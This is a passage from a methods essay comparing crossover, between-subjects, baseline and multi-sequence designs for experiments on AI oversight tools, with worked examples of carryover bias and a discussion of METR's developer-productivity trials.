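In the example, the variance is 15 for the between-subjects design and 5.6 for the crossover. A bias of about 3.1 points adds 9.4 to the crossover's mean squared error, which makes the two designs equally accurate. The bias is half the difference in carryover, so a difference of about 6 points produces it. The earlier worked example has a difference of that size, and the later gap in the investment game is about as large.

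The threshold depends on the size of the study:

| Participants | Standard error, between-subjects | Standard error, crossover | Bias that cancels the advantage | How often the crossover's 95% interval contains the truth if the bias is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 91% |
| 60 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 240 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 28% |

A crossover is the more accurate design with 12 specialists, even if the carryover difference is 13 points. With 240 crowdworkers, a difference of just over 3 points cancels that advantage, and the narrow confidence interval will usually mislead readers who trust it. Crossovers are therefore easiest to defend in small studies, where estimates are imprecise under either design.

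The thresholds are lower if participants in the between-subjects design also do two blocks. With 60 people, the two designs are then equal at a bias of 1.9 points, which corresponds to a carryover difference of just under 4 points.

### How consistent people's scores are

These calculations depend on r, which few researchers report. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022) calculated r for 35 crossover experiments in software engineering. Their estimates of the typical value were all between 0.2 and 0.3, well below the 0.7 they cite for studies that give people the same test twice. A crossover would save 70% of the testing time if r were 0.7, but it saves only 20% to 30% at the values they found.

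The crossover still needs fewer people. Kitchenham and colleagues show that to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power, a between-subjects design needs 64 people per group, while a crossover needs only 32 per sequence even if r is zero. At r = 0, though, this advantage comes entirely from asking each person to do twice as much, and the comparison does not count the longer sessions.

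Kitchenham and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether such experiments measure skill properly. Software engineers are supposed to differ greatly in ability, so someone who does well with one technique should usually do well with another. If the correlation between the two results, r, is low, they suggest that the tasks may have been too simple, the student participants too alike or the training too short. Learning one technique might also have affected how well people used the other. They recommend that researchers report r and discuss the reasons if it is below 0.3. Their sample was not random, since members of the team had written 12 of the 15 papers.

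Short blocks are another likely cause of low correlations in studies of AI oversight, because luck has more influence on a short test. If people's underlying accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, r will be about 0.5 with twenty questions per block but only 0.16 with four. If short blocks are the cause, the remedy is to add questions.

A high correlation does not rule out carryover. If using the tool first adds 6 points to everyone's later unaided score, people keep the same ranking and the correlation does not change, but the estimate is wrong by 3 points.

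### Starting everyone unaided

In a baseline design, everyone works unaided in the first block, and the researcher then randomly gives half of them the tool. Nobody has used the tool before the comparison, so carryover from it cannot bias the result. Practice affects both groups equally. The design estimates what the tool adds for people who already have some experience doing the task unaided.

The researcher should include the baseline score in a regression rather than subtract it from the later score. With r at 0.25, subtracting would raise the standard error from 3.9 to 4.7, because the baseline score contains more noise than useful information about the person. Subtraction helps only when r is above 0.5. Even regression gains very little at an r of 0.25, and the researcher would gain more by dropping the baseline and keeping people in their assigned condition for both blocks. With r at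 0.7, regression on the baseline would reduce the standard error to 2.8.

An unaided block can also change how people respond to the tool, as may have happened when participants priced apartments before seeing the model. Ho and Min describe a similar case from a survey experiment by Clifford and colleagues. Researchers told respondents that foreign aid was less than 1% of the federal budget and asked whether it should rise or fall. The estimated effect of this information differed substantially when respondents had already given an opinion. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the baseline design, but the result may not apply to people who use the tool from the start.

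### Reporting the first block of a crossover

A researcher who runs an AB/BA study can report the first-block estimate beside the usual one without collecting more data. The first-block estimate requires no assumption about carryover, but its standard error in the 60-person example is 3.9, compared with 2.4 for the usual estimate. For small studies with yes-or-no outcomes, Ho and Min suggest Fisher's exact test, which does not require a large sample.

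The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a single study of this size could not reliably detect a bias of 3 points. If ten such studies of the same tool reported the gap, the average would have a standard error of about 1 point, and a consistent bias of 3 points would be easy to detect. The researcher should choose the main estimate before seeing the data, because choosing it based on the gap would reintroduce the errors of the two-stage procedure.

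Ho and Min also discuss adjusting for whatever the first block changed. They simulated 1,000 participants whose first treatment altered a measured characteristic, such as physical activity, which then affected the second result. Adjusting for the characteristic gave the right answer, while accounting only for the period did not. But they designed the simulation so that carryover worked only through that characteristic. To use this method in the same way, a study of AI explanations would need to measure everything each person had learned about the AI's mistakes, and a short quiz between blocks would probably miss some of it.

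### Using all four sequences

If A means working with the tool and B means working without it, an AB/BA study leaves out the sequences AA and BB. Ho and Min's "sequential randomization" includes all four by randomly assigning each person's condition again in the second block. In the earlier worked example, the tool adds 10 points, practice adds 4, and using the tool first adds 6 to later unaided work. The second-block averages would be:

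| Condition in first block | With tool in second block | Unaided in second block |
|---|---|---|
| With tool | 74 | 70 |
| Unaided | 74 | 64 |

An AB/BA study would yield only the 70 for unaided work after tool use and the 74 for tool use after unaided work. With all four averages, the researcher can see that the tool adds 10 points for people who have not used it before and 4 for people who have. The carryover to unaided work is 70 − 64 = 6, and the carryover to later work with the tool is 74 − 74 = 0.

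Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, define a separate treatment effect for each possible history. The second block has two such effects, and this design can estimate both without assuming anything about carryover. The drawback is lower precision. With 60 people, each sequence has 15, and a comparison between two of the second-block averages has a standard error of 5.5 points.

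The researcher can gain precision by assuming that the tool's carryover is the same whichever condition follows. A regression that includes the previous condition then estimates the tool's effect with a standard error of 2.7, only slightly above the crossover's 2.4. An AB/BA study does not allow this regression.

But the assumption may be wrong. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) criticizes an earlier analysis of the four-sequence design for relying on it, and *Optimal cross-over designs for full interaction models* (2014) warns that assuming simple additive carryover may be unrealistic and may bias the estimates. The assumption is wrong in the worked example, where what people learn from the tool helps them only when they work unaided. The regression would give about 8.5 instead of 10. That error is still only half as large as the crossover's,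 and the four averages would help the researcher notice the problem.

Random assignment in the second block also helps if a tedious first block drives impatient people away, because those who remain still have an equal chance of getting the tool. For this to work, the researcher should make the second assignment only when the second block begins. In Ho and Min's simulation, this design gave unbiased estimates whether or not the analysis adjusted for the characteristic that the first treatment had changed. Ho and Min still prefer between-subjects designs when researchers have a choice, because re-randomizing does not erase what people have learned.

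### Adding a third block

Researchers can also give half the participants the sequence ABB and the other half BAA, where A is working with the tool and B is working unaided. Carryover from the tool then raises the ABB group's average in the second block, when they work unaided, and the BAA group's average in the third, when they use the tool again. If the two increases are equal, they cancel when the researcher compares each person's first block with the average of their other two.

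With 60 people the standard error is about 2.1 points, so 45 people would give the same precision as the 60-person crossover. Each person does 50% more work, which increases fatigue and gives people another chance to drop out. Koner notes that dropout complicates the analysis of trials with more than two periods.

The design also assumes that carryover lasts only one block and is the same whatever comes next. If the 6-point carryover from the tool helps only unaided work and fades after one block, the estimate in the worked example is 8.5. If it lasts, the estimate is 7, no better than the crossover's. The extra block therefore protects poorly against lasting lessons, such as knowing that the AI mixes up dates.

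Choosing between these designs is harder when outcomes are right or wrong, because each design's precision then depends on how often people succeed. *Optimal two-treatment crossover designs for binary response models* (2015) compares ABB/BAA with other three-period designs for such outcomes under a range of assumptions. Researchers planning a study can make the same kind of comparison by simulating each design with the success rates they expect.

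### Assigning the tool item by item

Researchers can also randomize, for each question, whether a participant sees the tool. Practice and fatigue then affect both conditions about equally, and each person provides many comparisons. But every participant soon has experience with the tool. If participants learn things from it that help only on unaided questions, nearly all unaided questions benefit, compared with half in an AB/BA study. In the worked example, this could lower the estimate from 10 to about 4. If what they learn helps equally with and without the tool, it does not bias the estimate in this way.

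When each question is assigned separately to tool or no tool, there are 512 possible histories by the tenth question, so no study can estimate the tool's effect separately for each. The researcher has to average over them or assume that only the last few questions matter. Item-by-item assignment is also a bad choice for ratings, because comparing the two conditions affects how participants rate them.

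A trial of AI coding tools by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows other limits of this design. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such tools saved developers time. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Across 246 completed tasks, allowing AI increased the average time by 19%, although the developers believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

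Before developers knew a task's condition, the researchers had asked them to forecast how long the task would take. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, partly because the tasks assigned to that condition were, by chance, slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the figure to 19%.

In the study by Becker and colleagues, developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh, fatigue would have made AI look worse. The researchers heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer did not meaningfully change the result, so early inexperience with the tools probably does not explain the slowdown with AI. That check cannot show whether using AI changed how well developers worked without it.

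The design became harder to use as the tools improved. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI on half their work. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. Some developers worked on other tasks while AI agents were running, which made their hours hard to count.

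The new estimates were an 18% reduction in time for returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the missing tasks and developers were likely those that AI helped most. Random assignment could not correct this because it applied only to the tasks that developers submitted.

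METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would be less precise and might deter even more developers. METR also plans to use questionnaires. Respondents to its May survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied.

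This kind of selection is less of a problem in studies of oversight tools when the researchers supply the questions. But reviewers who have come to depend on a tool may refuse to work without it, or put in less effort if they do work without it.

### Waiting between blocks

Any design with more than one block can include a washout. This may reduce the carryover, but the formula for the bias stays the same. If a week's break halves a 6-point carryover difference, the bias of an AB/BA study falls from 3 points to 1.5.

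Breaks cause some participants to drop out. If a fifth of the 60 people do not return, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 2.7, and those who do return may be unusually patient. Jiang and Ding also warn that a washout may not undo what people have learned, as do Frattini and colleagues. Good training makes this problem worse, because people are less likely to forget a way of checking answers before the next block if they have learned it well.

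Kitchenham and colleagues therefore consider crossovers much less risky for comparing working conditions, such as background noise, than for comparing methods that people have to learn. Changing the font of an explanation is closer to changing a working condition, while a critique that shows people how to find errors in code is closer to a method.

### What a mixed model can add

The mixed model, the regression that the software engineering guidelines recommend, can also include a term for each item:

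score = condition + period + sequence + person + item + noise

For right-or-wrong answers, the log-odds of a correct answer replace the score, and there is no separate noise term. The item terms account for differences in question difficulty. The researcher can also let the tool's effect vary between people and between items, which matters if the result is meant to apply to new questions.

If the tool's benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, this variation alone gives the average benefit over forty questions a standard error of 2.4 points. That is as large as the standard error from sampling participants in the crossover example. Researchers can reduce it by writing more questions, but not by recruiting more participants.

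No version of this model can estimate carryover from an AB/BA study, because either carryover or an initial difference between the groups could produce the same four averages. Replacing the sequence term with a carryover term is equivalent to estimating the tool's effect from the first block alone, which increases the standard error.

The four-sequence design provides the missing comparisons, so its data can support a carryover term in the model. Researchers should still report the average for each sequence and block so that readers can judge whether the model's assumptions about carryover are plausible.

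### Choosing a design

Researchers have little reason to risk carryover when participants are plentiful. They can assign each crowdworker to a single condition and recruit more crowdworkers to make up for the lost precision. With scarce specialists, the choice of design depends on how much the tool is likely to teach them or make them dependent on it. Some research questions, such as how well people work after a tool is taken away, require a particular design however many people are available.

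| Outcome | Participants | Likely carryover | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliance | Plentiful | Any | Between-subjects, with several blocks in one condition |
| Accuracy or reliance | Scarce | Small, as with two layouts of the same explanation | AB/BA, with first-block results reported |
| Accuracy or reliance | Scarce | Uncertain, or lasting lessons or dependence | All four sequences; AB/BA if there are only about a dozen people |
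| Accuracy or reliance | Scarce but available for long sessions | Fades within one block | ABB/BAA |
| Benefit of adding a tool to existing practice | Any | Any | Baseline without the new tool, then random assignment |
| Speed | Plentiful | Any | Between-subjects, after practice on the task |
| Speed | Scarce | Small | AB/BA with a period term, after practice on the task |
| Ratings by people who will use one tool | Any | Comparison effects likely | Between-subjects |
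| Ratings by people who will choose between tools | Any | Comparison is part of the question | AB/BA |
| Unaided skill after using a tool | Any | Carryover is the outcome | Random assignment to one condition, then an unaided test for everyone |
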